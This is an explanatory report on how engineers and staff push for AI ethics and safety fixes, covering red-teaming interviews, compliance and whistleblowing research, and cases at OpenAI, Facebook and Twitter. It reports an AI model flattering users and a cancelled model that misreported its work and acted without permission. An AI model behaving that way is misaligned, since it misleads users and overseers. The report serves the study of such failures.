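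Engineers who handle ethics work well can get stuck with it. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, many of whom saw ethics questionnaires as a chore that kept them from real work. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out how to get a product through the release steps, including the ethics paperwork, and her colleagues then gave her the job every time. They looked down on the task, and it took time away from the engineering that was more likely to earn her a promotion.

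Widder also found that colleagues took ethical concerns more seriously when they came with numbers and gave less weight to people who spoke from their own experience. A Spanish-speaking engineer may be right that the assistant's answers would confuse her mother, but her team will probably take her more seriously if she reports five errors in two hundred answers. This risks teaching the team to ignore problems that nobody has counted.

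### When a team feels free to criticise

Checklists can make it safer to raise a problem. In an earlier study of fairness checklists, some workers feared that colleagues would label them troublemakers for bringing up fairness. A checklist let them say they were only going through the questions. Fairness teams have similarly added their questions to a privacy review that everyone already expects, which researchers call "piggybacking". The insurance engineer could ask to add a line to the launch form about which languages the team has tested.

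However, a list suggests that anything missing from it is someone else's responsibility. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) mentions a satirical paper about a system that meets every standard of fairness, accountability and transparency while turning old people into slurry. Teams need what *Power and Play* calls a "license to critique", a sense that members may raise concerns the official list doesn't cover.

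To find out what affects this, the researchers recruited 16 people in four existing teams, three from companies and one of activists. Each team spent an hour and a half playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game modelled on party games. One card names a product, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards that name a type of user or an unlikely event, such as a blind customer or a swarm of locusts, and discuss what might happen. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players and asked how the game differed from their usual discussions.

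Power within the group limited what people felt able to say at work, as did "scope", the idea that certain problems lay outside the team's job. The game led to broader conversations, but Widder and colleagues doubt that it would change products, because people can agree that locusts would be bad for food delivery without committing to do anything. They think the game is more likely to show people which colleagues share their doubts.

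That could be worth ninety minutes to an engineer who feels alone, as long as the colleagues she finds then agree on who will speak to the manager. The evidence is limited, though. All four teams had discussed AI ethics before, and other teams refused to take part because their work was sensitive. People who freely criticise imaginary products in front of a researcher may still not speak up about problems with their own.

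### Red teaming

Some employees have explicit permission to criticise a product. Red teamers, for example, deliberately try to make a system fail so they can find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or were closely involved in that work. Most were in their twenties, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Several worked at universities rather than companies.

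Most interviewees said testing began only after developers had built the product, and a few said it began just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem was expensive. On the fifth day of one test, a red teamer's boss hinted that a win for the "blue team", the people defending the system, would save trouble.

A project on weather prediction software shows how quickly a company's attitude can change:

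1. The testers got the system to produce false reports of weather disasters and made them entertaining. Managers liked these so much that they considered using them for publicity.
2. The testers then got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that it relied on.
3. The defenders had no way to repair this, because the weakness lay in the system's basic design.
4. Managers became furious and ordered the testers to stop.

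This fits what Widder's earlier survey suggested about engineers' concerns, since people at the company enjoyed a superficial failure but resented a fundamental one. It also suggests that an engineer should try to break a product while it is still being designed. Asking a few hostile questions then might take her an hour, and nobody has a launch date to defend yet.

Regulation helped some of these testers less than one might expect. Two worked from lists of banned words, one with four or five thousand entries, and mainly checked whether the model would repeat the words. An engineer at an online retailer said that being the safest company would make the product worse for customers, while regulators would notice only the worst offender. On compliance, she said, "we'll aim to be the second least". A rule can therefore prompt a company to start safety testing while also giving it a reason to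 do no more than the rule requires.

The testers were often few and junior. On one government project, six of them faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some spent long hours looking at disturbing material with no psychological support. At one company, managers gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women, who they thought were less likely to quit.

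One tester gained influence through better technique. He needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model and couldn't find enough online, so he had ChatGPT rewrite single examples into many versions. His colleagues adopted the method, and their team began to lead the exercises, which the defenders had led before. He didn't say whether the company fixed more of the problems the team found.

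Red teamers who work closely with developers can also become less useful. One interviewee said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults that follow from that training, which its developers have already defended against. The insurance engineer's knowledge of her own product may limit her in the same way. She noticed the Spanish errors by reading test conversations, but a customer who has never seen the system might quickly find a different problem.

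Ren and colleagues can't say how common any of this is, even in China. The laboratories that build the most capable models may treat their testers better or worse. Deng and colleagues found little research on how those laboratories work, or on responsible AI practice in generative AI generally.

### When everyone shares the goal

Commercial pressure doesn't seem to explain all these difficulties. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) studied a field where that explanation is weaker. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people who design, use or oversee AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, including police officers, researchers, software developers and people from civil society organisations. Nearly everyone in this field wants to reduce exploitation, yet some ethical concerns still never made it into the software, or made it in only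 in a narrower form.

The researchers attribute much of this to people's professions, which affect what they recognise as a problem. An investigator may see certain features of an escort advertisement as useful signs of trafficking. A support worker may point out that the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so the software could draw police attention to people who have not been trafficked. Both want to protect victims, so better intentions would not resolve their disagreement.

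Some interviewees worked for commercial organisations, so this is not a clean comparison with companies that sell AI for profit. But it gives the insurance engineer a reason to ask her manager why he objects before she concludes that he only cares about the launch date. He may think a Spanish-speaking customer is better off with an assistant that is right 97.5% of the time than with an hour on hold, and she would need a different argument to change his mind.

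## Evidence from ethics officers and internal reporting in other industries

Companies employed compliance officers, privacy officers and equal opportunity staff long before they had AI ethics teams. Some researchers who studied these roles had data that interviews with AI staff don't provide, such as who became a manager or how many lawsuits a company faced. Their results provide a check on what AI ethics staff say about their own work, but only a rough one, because outside inspection of AI is newer, AI products change faster, and the harm they do is harder to trace.

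### Compliance officers and their colleagues

Ethics and compliance officers are responsible for getting employees to obey the law and company rules. In *Legitimating the legitimate* (2014), Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues studied these officers using grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from what they hear instead of testing an existing one. Companies had mostly hired the officers to answer doubts from outside, often after scandals, but the officers then met colleagues who doubted that the job was legitimate at all. In the University of Kansas School of Business' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017), den Nieuwenboer says that people think of business as rational and focused on profit, so managers find ethical questions harder to discuss and easier to ignore.

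Officers therefore have to work to win acceptance, which Treviño and colleagues call "legitimacy work". Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict roughly this for a post that a company creates to satisfy outsiders. *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work*, a later paper by much the same team, explains that acceptance is hard to keep because colleagues see the officer as a threat and the officer feels threatened in return. The easiest way to seem less threatening is to ask for less, so an officer may keep acceptance by giving up some of the influence it was meant to bring.

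This evidence comes largely from officers' own accounts, without a comparison group. Auditors and company lawyers annoy their colleagues too, so the hostility toward ethics officers may have little to do with ethics. It probably occurs at AI companies as well, because Ali's interviewees described it. A rank-and-file engineer has an advantage because her team already accepts her as a member.

### The dispute over privacy officers

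Researchers disagree more sharply about privacy officers. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, the law and information scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders. They then extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, they report almost a hundred interviews and say privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the law professor Ari Waldman summarised their work as showing that these officers were getting their companies to build privacy into the design of new products.

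Waldman was much more pessimistic. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell privacy software, and watched demonstrations of their products. He concluded that "mere symbols of compliance" were taking the place of real protection. According to Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), these symbols included privacy policies, impact assessments, training, audits and paper trails. His book *Industry Unbound* draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the companies in the book employed well-meaning, well-trained privacy staff but limited their influence and used their work to help collect more data.

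The disagreement probably comes partly from whom the researchers interviewed. If only one company in twenty has a powerful privacy officer, a researcher who asks privacy officers to name the leaders in their field will mostly meet officers from those few companies. Bamberger and Mulligan also interviewed engineers, but they told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that these engineers worked at the same firms. Although their interviews are good evidence that a privacy officer can have real influence, they are weak evidence that most do.

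Bamberger and Mulligan studied officers' authority and the practices they had set up, while Waldman asked whether such practices protected anyone. An impact assessment that every team completes would impress Bamberger and Mulligan, but Waldman would want to know whether any team collected less data because of it. Waldman's 2020 article also appeared as companies were setting up new structures for privacy laws in Europe and California, so some of what he saw may have been hasty early work. One privacy lawyer told Axios that it was wrong to conclude that assessments weren't working.

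The findings on vague laws are the hardest to reconcile. According to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground*, companies had the strongest privacy practices in the two countries with more ambiguous regulation, Germany and the United States. In France and Spain, where rules were more detailed, companies tended to concentrate on compliance procedures. Waldman, however, thinks companies use the room that privacy law leaves them to "recast and reframe it to benefit themselves". Both could be true if vague laws give power to whoever interprets them inside the company, which may be a strong privacy officer at one firm and a cost-conscious legal department at another. With only five countries, though, something other than the wording of the laws could easily explain the pattern.

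Waldman's account seems to fit the average AI company better. AI law is new and often vague, and the studies in the last section found that many ethics staff lack the authority held by the leaders Bamberger and Mulligan studied. The insurance engineer can find out which kind of company she works for by asking a reviewer when an assessment last changed a design. If nobody can think of an example, she should spend her time on the product's tests rather than the assessment form.

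### Training people or making someone responsible

Data on promotions allow a stronger test. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Employers above a certain size must report the race and sex of their staff to the federal government each year. The researchers combined these reports with a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven diversity programmes. They then estimated how the mix of managers by race and sex changed within each workplace after each programme began, allowing for changes in the economy, the labour market and the law.

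The table gives the average share of managers from each group when workplaces adopted a programme, followed by the estimated share with the programme in place.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Diversity training for managers | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |

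Making someone responsible for diversity helped white women, black women and black men. Training did not reliably help any of the three groups. The small rise for black men could easily be chance, and the fall for black women was statistically significant. Training was still twice as common as committees by 2002. It did more for white women in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for diversity.

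A workplace might appoint a committee because it has just become serious about diversity, and might have promoted more women anyway. Kalev and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They looked only at workplaces that eventually adopted a given programme, and they allowed for unknown events two or three years beforehand that could have prompted both the programme and the promotions. The results barely changed. New directors who appointed a committee and promoted more women in the same year could still skew the results, but it would take many of them to produce the whole pattern.

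Kim, Kalev and Dobbin suggest in a later paper that task forces work because they involve managers in finding solutions, whereas less effective programmes treat managers as the problem. An engineer who wants to send her product manager on an ethics course risks making the same mistake.

The effect in AI safety is probably in the same direction, but not the same size. Federal rules required contractors to give the person in charge of their affirmative action plan authority, resources and access to top management, which the ethics owners in Ali's interviews mostly lacked.

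Government contractors had to follow affirmative action rules, but becoming a contractor did not by itself increase any of the three groups' share of management. When federal officials reviewed a contractor's compliance, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 8%, as did the odds that a manager was a black man. AI companies face less inspection of this kind, and they have no equivalent of the annual staff count, which used the same categories for thirty years. A committee on AI errors might not know whether it was failing, particularly if the company replaced the model every few months. The insurance engineer could partly make up for this by asking her director to make two named people, one from engineering and one from customer service, responsible for a monthly error rate for each language.

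### What more reports mean

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms, which have had to run internal reporting systems since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting. Firms with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller. These results suggest that the number of reports does not mainly reflect how much is going wrong. A company that encourages people to report problems will probably receive more reports, and its managers may conclude from the increase alone that things are getting worse.

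*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures for lawsuits from an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 firms. The figures compare firms one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their internal reporting systems, roughly the gap between an average firm and one more active than five in six others.

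| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlement amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

For a firm that would otherwise face 50 lawsuits over the next year, the difference is about two lawsuits. The researchers found no sign that firms whose internal reporting systems were used more also had more employees going to regulators.

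Good management could explain much of this. Firms that used their internal reporting systems heavily were older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. A well-run company may both listen to its staff and avoid lawsuits, without the first causing the second. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure but did not assign reporting systems at random. Their data came from NAVEX, which sells such systems and benefits from the conclusion.

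An AI company may not see the same benefit. More than half of the reports concerned human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination. About 8% concerned workplace safety, which usually means danger to staff rather than customers, and fewer than 1% concerned accounting, although accounting was the reason for the law. A report about an assistant that misstates a customer's cover doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. The customer may also never discover why she received a bill, so the company may escape a lawsuit whether or not it listened to its engineer.

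There is still good reason not to treat reports as bad news. *Whistleblowing* (2026), a summary of NAVEX's latest data, gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, the highest yet. In a 2018 article that NAVEX republished, Stubben and Welch said many executive teams had a "goal" of receiving none, which a company can easily achieve by not telling anyone how to report. If the insurance engineer sets up a form for reporting wrong answers, she should warn her manager beforehand that the count will rise. Otherwise he may mistake the effect of more checking for a decline in the assistant's accuracy.

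### How often people suffer for reporting

The most widely quoted recent figure on retaliation comes from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2023), an American nonprofit that surveys employees around the world. Among those who had reported misconduct, 46% said they had suffered retaliation. Jaeger, a compliance writer, gives the same figure for the 2020 report. The Initiative has changed its questions, so comparing its results with earlier surveys can't show whether retaliation has become more common worldwide.

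Other sources give much lower numbers for retaliation, largely because they count different things. The accounting firm EY's survey, the *Global Integrity Report*, asked people whether they had experienced or witnessed retaliation. JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures* gives NAVEX's figures for retaliation complaints made through internal systems.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
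|---|---|---|
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | People who reported misconduct and say they suffered retaliation | 46% |
| EY | Employees who suffered or witnessed retaliation after a report | 16% |
| EY | Board members who suffered or witnessed it | About 40% |
| JD Supra | Share of internal reports that allege retaliation, at the median organisation in 2024 | 3.08% |
| JD Supra | Share of those allegations that investigators substantiated | 18% |

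The 46% figure is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to report, because it covers only people who did. But it measures what they believed, and someone who misses a promotion after complaining may blame the complaint when the manager just preferred another candidate. The low rate of substantiation is consistent with such mistakes, but also with retaliation being hard to prove, especially when the company is investigating itself. Surveys of current employees can miss people who lost their jobs, so the true rate may be higher.

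People may also report mainly where they expect to be safe. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on more than 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, found that half of those who witness misconduct don't report it. If those who stay silent have worse managers than those who report, the retaliation rate would be higher than 46% if everyone reported.

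An engineer who reports five wrong answers probably runs a lower risk than these figures suggest, because she isn't accusing anyone of misconduct. Her risk rises if she says the team knew about the errors and hid them, since somebody's job may then depend on her being wrong. Retaliation may also be unusually hard to tell from ordinary change in AI, because teams reorganise so often that a manager can move her off a product without anybody finding it strange.

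### Two hospitals and one new rule

Much retaliation would never appear in a complaint. Katherine Kellogg (2009) observed this kind of retaliation at two American teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore in *Operating Room*. Trainee surgeons there traditionally worked 100 to 120 hours a week, and a new regulation was about to limit them to 80. Both hospitals created night teams so that interns, the most junior trainees, could hand over routine work and go home.

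Interns were now supposed to give this work to people senior to them, which broke a strict hierarchy. Many surgeons and senior trainees thought that handing patients over was dangerous, or that interns should suffer as they themselves had. They gossiped about interns who tried it. Several surgeons told Kellogg that they spent less time teaching those interns in the operating room.

Kellogg observed the hospitals for 15 months and tracked 101 sign-outs, meetings where one trainee hands patients over to another. Before the change, interns handed over routine work in none of the sign-outs observed. Once each hospital had settled into a pattern, interns at Advent did so in 91% of 35 sign-outs, and interns at Bayshore in none of 30.

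The hospitals had begun with similar numbers of supporters, 12 senior trainees and 20 interns at Advent and 11 and 23 at Bayshore. Supporters at both complained about their opponents over lunch, so having somewhere private to talk was not enough. Advent also held daily afternoon meetings in private rooms for everyone needed to make a handover work: the chief trainee, the daytime senior, the intern and the night doctor. In months when the rota happened to put four supporters together, they could settle practical details, such as who would write up patients' notes after a busy night. Bayshore held its meetings in a lounge where other trainees were using the computers, and one of the people needed was usually missing.

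These groups gave Advent's interns enough support to keep trying when night doctors "forgot" work they had been given. The surgeons eventually tired of the disruption and, ten and a half months after the night teams began, agreed to replace the rotating seniors on the night team with an intern who supported the change. Bayshore's supporters had proposed the same solution but gave up when surgeons resisted.

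Advent was a larger and more prestigious hospital, which might have made it more open to change. Kellogg argues against this explanation because Advent's supporters attempted the change in afternoon meetings only when no opponents were present. Her argument is reasonable, but two hospitals can differ in many ways that nobody recorded, and she looked for the explanation after seeing the result. The 91% figure was also measured after the staffing change, so we can't use it to separate the effect of the meetings from the effect of removing reluctant seniors.

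Both hospitals also had advantages that a safety-minded engineer often lacks. They had a clear numerical limit to meet, they could lose their accreditation for exceeding it, and their directors wanted the change. Even so, Kellogg cites research finding that interns' hours met the new limit at only a third of general surgery programmes in the first year. An engineer without such a rule probably has worse odds. Her managers may also prefer not to count errors. Directors at both hospitals avoided asking trainees for time sheets because the accrediting body could have demanded to see them, and an AI company's lawyers might object to a record of wrong answers for a similar reason.

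The choice of whom to invite is the part most likely to carry over. If the insurance engineer wants Spanish questions to go to human agents, she needs to talk regularly with the tester, someone from the call centre and whoever schedules releases, preferably people who already like the idea. A company-wide chat channel would be more like Bayshore's lounge. She should also settle the details before changing the software. At Advent, one patient was already on the way to surgery when staff discovered that the night doctor had not done the preparation an intern had handed over. If the call centre hasn't agreed to take the Spanish questions, customers who would have got a mostly reliable answer may get none.

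## Case histories of technical fixes that employees proposed

Kellogg could follow a change for fifteen months because she was in the hospitals while people argued about it. For technology companies, the closest substitutes are leaked memos, companies' accounts of their own mistakes and papers published by their staff. A few are detailed enough to trace a technical proposal from the first warning to its outcome years later. Most of the people who made these proposals had some official reason to look for problems, so an engineer without one would probably have a harder time.

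### Testers against the numbers at OpenAI

When OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it gave more weight to users' approval in an A/B test than to its expert testers' unease. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that engineers had built many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. Users preferred one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it the next day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success.

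Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had doubts about HH because it found that the model did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise.

The two accounts disagree about how clearly the testers raised their concerns. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the people who approved the launch. The lesson of the case depends on whether the testers failed to name the problem or named it but didn't stop the launch.

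The A/B test was also badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then measured whether users liked the result. It could also easily miss serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in a test of 10,000. ChatGPT may not have caused their condition, but even if HH had made all seven much worse, the average rating would hardly have changed.

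Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's staff were already working on one when HH came out.

OpenAI withdrew HH within days and restored the March version, which chief executive Sam Altman said was also too flattering. The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced it in August, was less likely to validate users' delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that a further update in October had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

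The same month, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had already brought GPT-4o back for paying customers who missed its warmth. It announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

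Outsiders can't easily check whether such improvements last. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in long conversations, in the chat window and through the API. When the researchers tested the same version of the API two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed.

OpenAI's promise to block launches over problems such as deception has had one apparent test. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company scrapped a model planned for October. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is the best evidence so far that OpenAI changed its practice along with its policy, but it is weak evidence that the testers of 2025 caused the change. Pearl doesn't connect the decision to the 2025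 rules or identify who first objected, and the cancellation followed a summer of alarming incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees were then arguing about Replika, an app that used the model to create artificial friends, which Krueger and others thought was too risky. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. By late 2025 OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults. Krueger said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

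### Predicted reshares at Facebook

Facebook staff had much better measurements than OpenAI's testers and still lost their most important argument. In 2018 the company, now Meta, rebuilt its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents to describe the scoring system. A like was worth one point, a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment or reshare 30. The feed favoured posts likely to earn more points.

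The company made the redesign partly because users were commenting and posting less, and it worried they might eventually leave. The redesign slowed the fall in comments, but publishers and political parties found that angry posts earned points. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed showing people fewer "deep reshares", which are reshared posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the ranking formula that raised a post's ranking if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would share or comment on it. A false rumour about a vaccine could therefore appear at the top of someone's feed partly because strangers were likely to argue about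 it.

Early tests showed that reducing this boost for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then presented Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with a proposal to extend the change. In her memo about the meeting, she wrote that he was open to testing it but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

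That condition was very hard to meet because the proposal worked by making posts less likely to set off long chains of comments and reshares, and MSI counted both. Almost any version strong enough to reduce the harm would also have lowered the MSI score.

Facebook staff kept looking for places where the company would accept the drawbacks of a fix. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked and undated Facebook note, describes a plan to test three ways of slowing reshares in countries at risk of violence. One was to drop the downstream prediction for all posts. Staff argued that the software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in these countries, so a fix limited to civic posts would miss them too. They planned to include 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, run the test for a month, and measure growth as well as inflammatory content. They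 also presented the changes as crisis measures, which required a much smaller commitment from managers than a permanent change everywhere.

The 2020 US election then made managers more receptive. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that employees told Zuckerberg in November 2020 that false claims about the vote were going viral. Facebook changed its ranking that month to favour better news sources. On 6 January 2021 a crowd that rejected the election result stormed the US Capitol, and Facebook drew criticism because protesters had organised on it.

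Five weeks later, Facebook announced in *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) that it would test ways of showing people less political content. The same Anna Stepanov was one of the two managers who signed the announcement. By that August, Facebook was experimenting with giving less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and by July 2022 it had applied this change worldwide. The company said it was responding to users who wanted less politics in their feeds.

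The change in ranking seems to have had a large effect. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers more than five million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions per post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to pages such as Walmart's and the National Football League's rose. The news organisations were posting at least as much as before, and Facebook had not lost users, so the ranking is the most likely explanation. Low-quality outlets lost the most, but reliable ones also lost a great deal. Facebook made many changes during this period, so the fall can't be attributed to any one of them.

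In January 2025, after Donald Trump's election, Meta ended this special treatment. Reactions to news, especially from low-quality sources, rose again, but the data cover only about five weeks after the change. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, confirms that the company now treats political posts more like other posts. Users can still choose a setting that shows them less politics.

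It's harder to say how much harm the change prevented while it lasted. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* summarises a 2023 study in *Science*, which found that reshares spread political news more widely but had no detectable effect on people's beliefs or opinions. That study covered one American election, while the staff who wrote the leaked note were mainly worried about violence in countries like Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. Less exposure to inflammatory posts could matter there even if it didn't change Americans' opinions.

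### Cropped photographs at Twitter

In 2018 Twitter began using a machine learning model to crop photographs, so that previews were a consistent size and people could see more posts at a glance. The model was trained on records of where people look first. It scored every part of a picture, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

The first warning to get a response from Twitter came from users. In September 2020, a doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted that the automatic crop favoured his own white face over a Black colleague's, and thousands of people began trying it on their own pictures. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its analyses so far had shown no racial or gender bias, but it promised more tests and said it was already working to rely less on automatic cropping.

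Kyra Yee and Uthaipon Tantipongpipat, from Twitter's machine learning ethics team, ran the new tests with Shubhanshu Mishra, who was closer to a rank-and-file engineer because he worked on a team that improved models for understanding posts. They joined pictures of two people at random and recorded whom the model chose. A fair model would choose each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported that the model favoured white people over Black people by four percentage points and women over men by eight. The researchers found no evidence for another complaint, that the crop tended to focus on women's bodies. About three pictures in a hundred were centred away from the head, often on something like the number on a sports shirt.

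*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) explains how the cropping software could exaggerate small differences. If one face scores 0.81 and the other 0.80, the first gets the whole crop. The paper recommends removing this kind of cropping rather than adjusting the scores to equalize results across groups, because even a perfectly balanced model would still decide for people how they appeared.

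Twitter started testing full-size photographs on phones in March 2021. Users liked them, and by the time the company published the results in May, it had launched them for everyone on its phone apps. The website launch took longer. Full photographs made the feed less uniform, but this was a minor drawback compared with losing comments and reshares.

The staff's paper probably deserves only part of the credit for the change, since Twitter had promised to reduce its use of automatic cropping before the staff finished their analysis. Their clearest contribution was to replace the company's earlier finding of no bias with a published measurement, and to argue against a narrower fix. Publishing was itself a risk, and Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* pointed out that any executive could easily have made a case against it.

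The ethics team then invited outsiders to look for further biases in the same software, for prizes of up to $3,500. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) describes how Rumman Chowdhury, the team's director, first won over the chief technology officer. Lawyers and staff in security and marketing had concerns, and Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, found that mentioning the officer's support helped to resolve them. The winning entry showed that the model preferred young, slim and light-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely centred on people in wheelchairs.

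Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the company laid off almost all of the team the following month. An engineer who later found a bias in one of the company's models would have had nobody like Chowdhury to take it to.

### How model cards spread

A proposal can stay in use after the employees who made it leave, if other companies copy it. In 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and several colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a short document, called a model card, stating what the model was for, how well it worked for different groups of people and where it shouldn't be used. Writing a model card takes staff time but doesn't require anyone to change the model or delay its release for long.

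Google published its first model cards in 2019. Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share models, made a card the standard front page for each model. OpenAI and other leading developers now publish longer versions, often called system cards, with major releases. Gebru and Mitchell had left Google by early 2021 in a dispute over their research, but by then the idea no longer depended on them. Mitchell later joined Hugging Face.

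Model cards are widely used, but many are incomplete. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face in 2024 and found that authors usually filled in the section on training but often left out evaluation and limitations, the parts a customer would most need. Google itself released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until about three weeks later, after critics complained.

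The norm of publishing model cards has had some influence even on xAI, Musk's AI company, which has a weak reputation for safety. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, and published one in August after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. xAI's own staff may already have been asking for one, or the company may have planned to publish it anyway. Either way, the critics could point to a specific missing document, which is easier to demand than a better attitude to safety.

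### Cost, timing, evidence and sponsors

| Proposal | Main cost | After a public failure? | Measurements? | Senior support? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back GPT-4o update | Fewer daily returns | No | Testers' impressions | Not enough | Refused, then withdrawn after launch |
| Extend Facebook's reshare fix to all posts | Comments and reshares | No | Yes | Team leader, but not chief executive | Refused |
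| Reduce the same signals for political posts | Comments and reshares on one subject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted, reversed in January 2025 |
| Stop automatic cropping at Twitter | Less uniform feed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted on phones |
| Publish model cards | Staff time | No | Little | Varied | Spread widely, with gaps |

The two Facebook proposals make the most useful comparison, because the company, the chief executive and much of the technical idea were the same. Zuckerberg refused the broad version in April 2020. Less than a year and a half later, after the attack on the Capitol, the company began testing a narrower one. The company also had less to lose from the narrower version, since it estimated that political content made up only about 3% of what people saw in their feeds, and it had new surveys in which users asked for less of that content. The attack probably helped, but this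 comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of having less to lose.

Measurements seem to have mattered less than an engineer might hope. Facebook's staff had experiments showing that their fix worked, but the chief executive put another metric first. Model cards spread with little proof that they reduced harm. A number may be most useful when a fix would do little harm to the business and managers sincerely disagree about whether there is a problem, as they did at Twitter. The insurance engineer's five wrong answers in two hundred could settle that kind of disagreement. They would be less likely to persuade a director who already accepts the number and has promised a large customer that the assistant will launch on Monday.

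Incidents can quickly change what managers will accept. OpenAI published its new launch commitments one week after it finished releasing HH. An engineer who starts designing a test after the bad headlines may miss the meeting where managers decide what to promise. Chowdhury had the idea for Twitter's competition three years before she found a company that would run it, and said of such moments that "you have to actually be ready". If the insurance engineer writes her Spanish tests now and managers turn them down, she can offer them again on the day a newspaper calls, with the running cost worked out.

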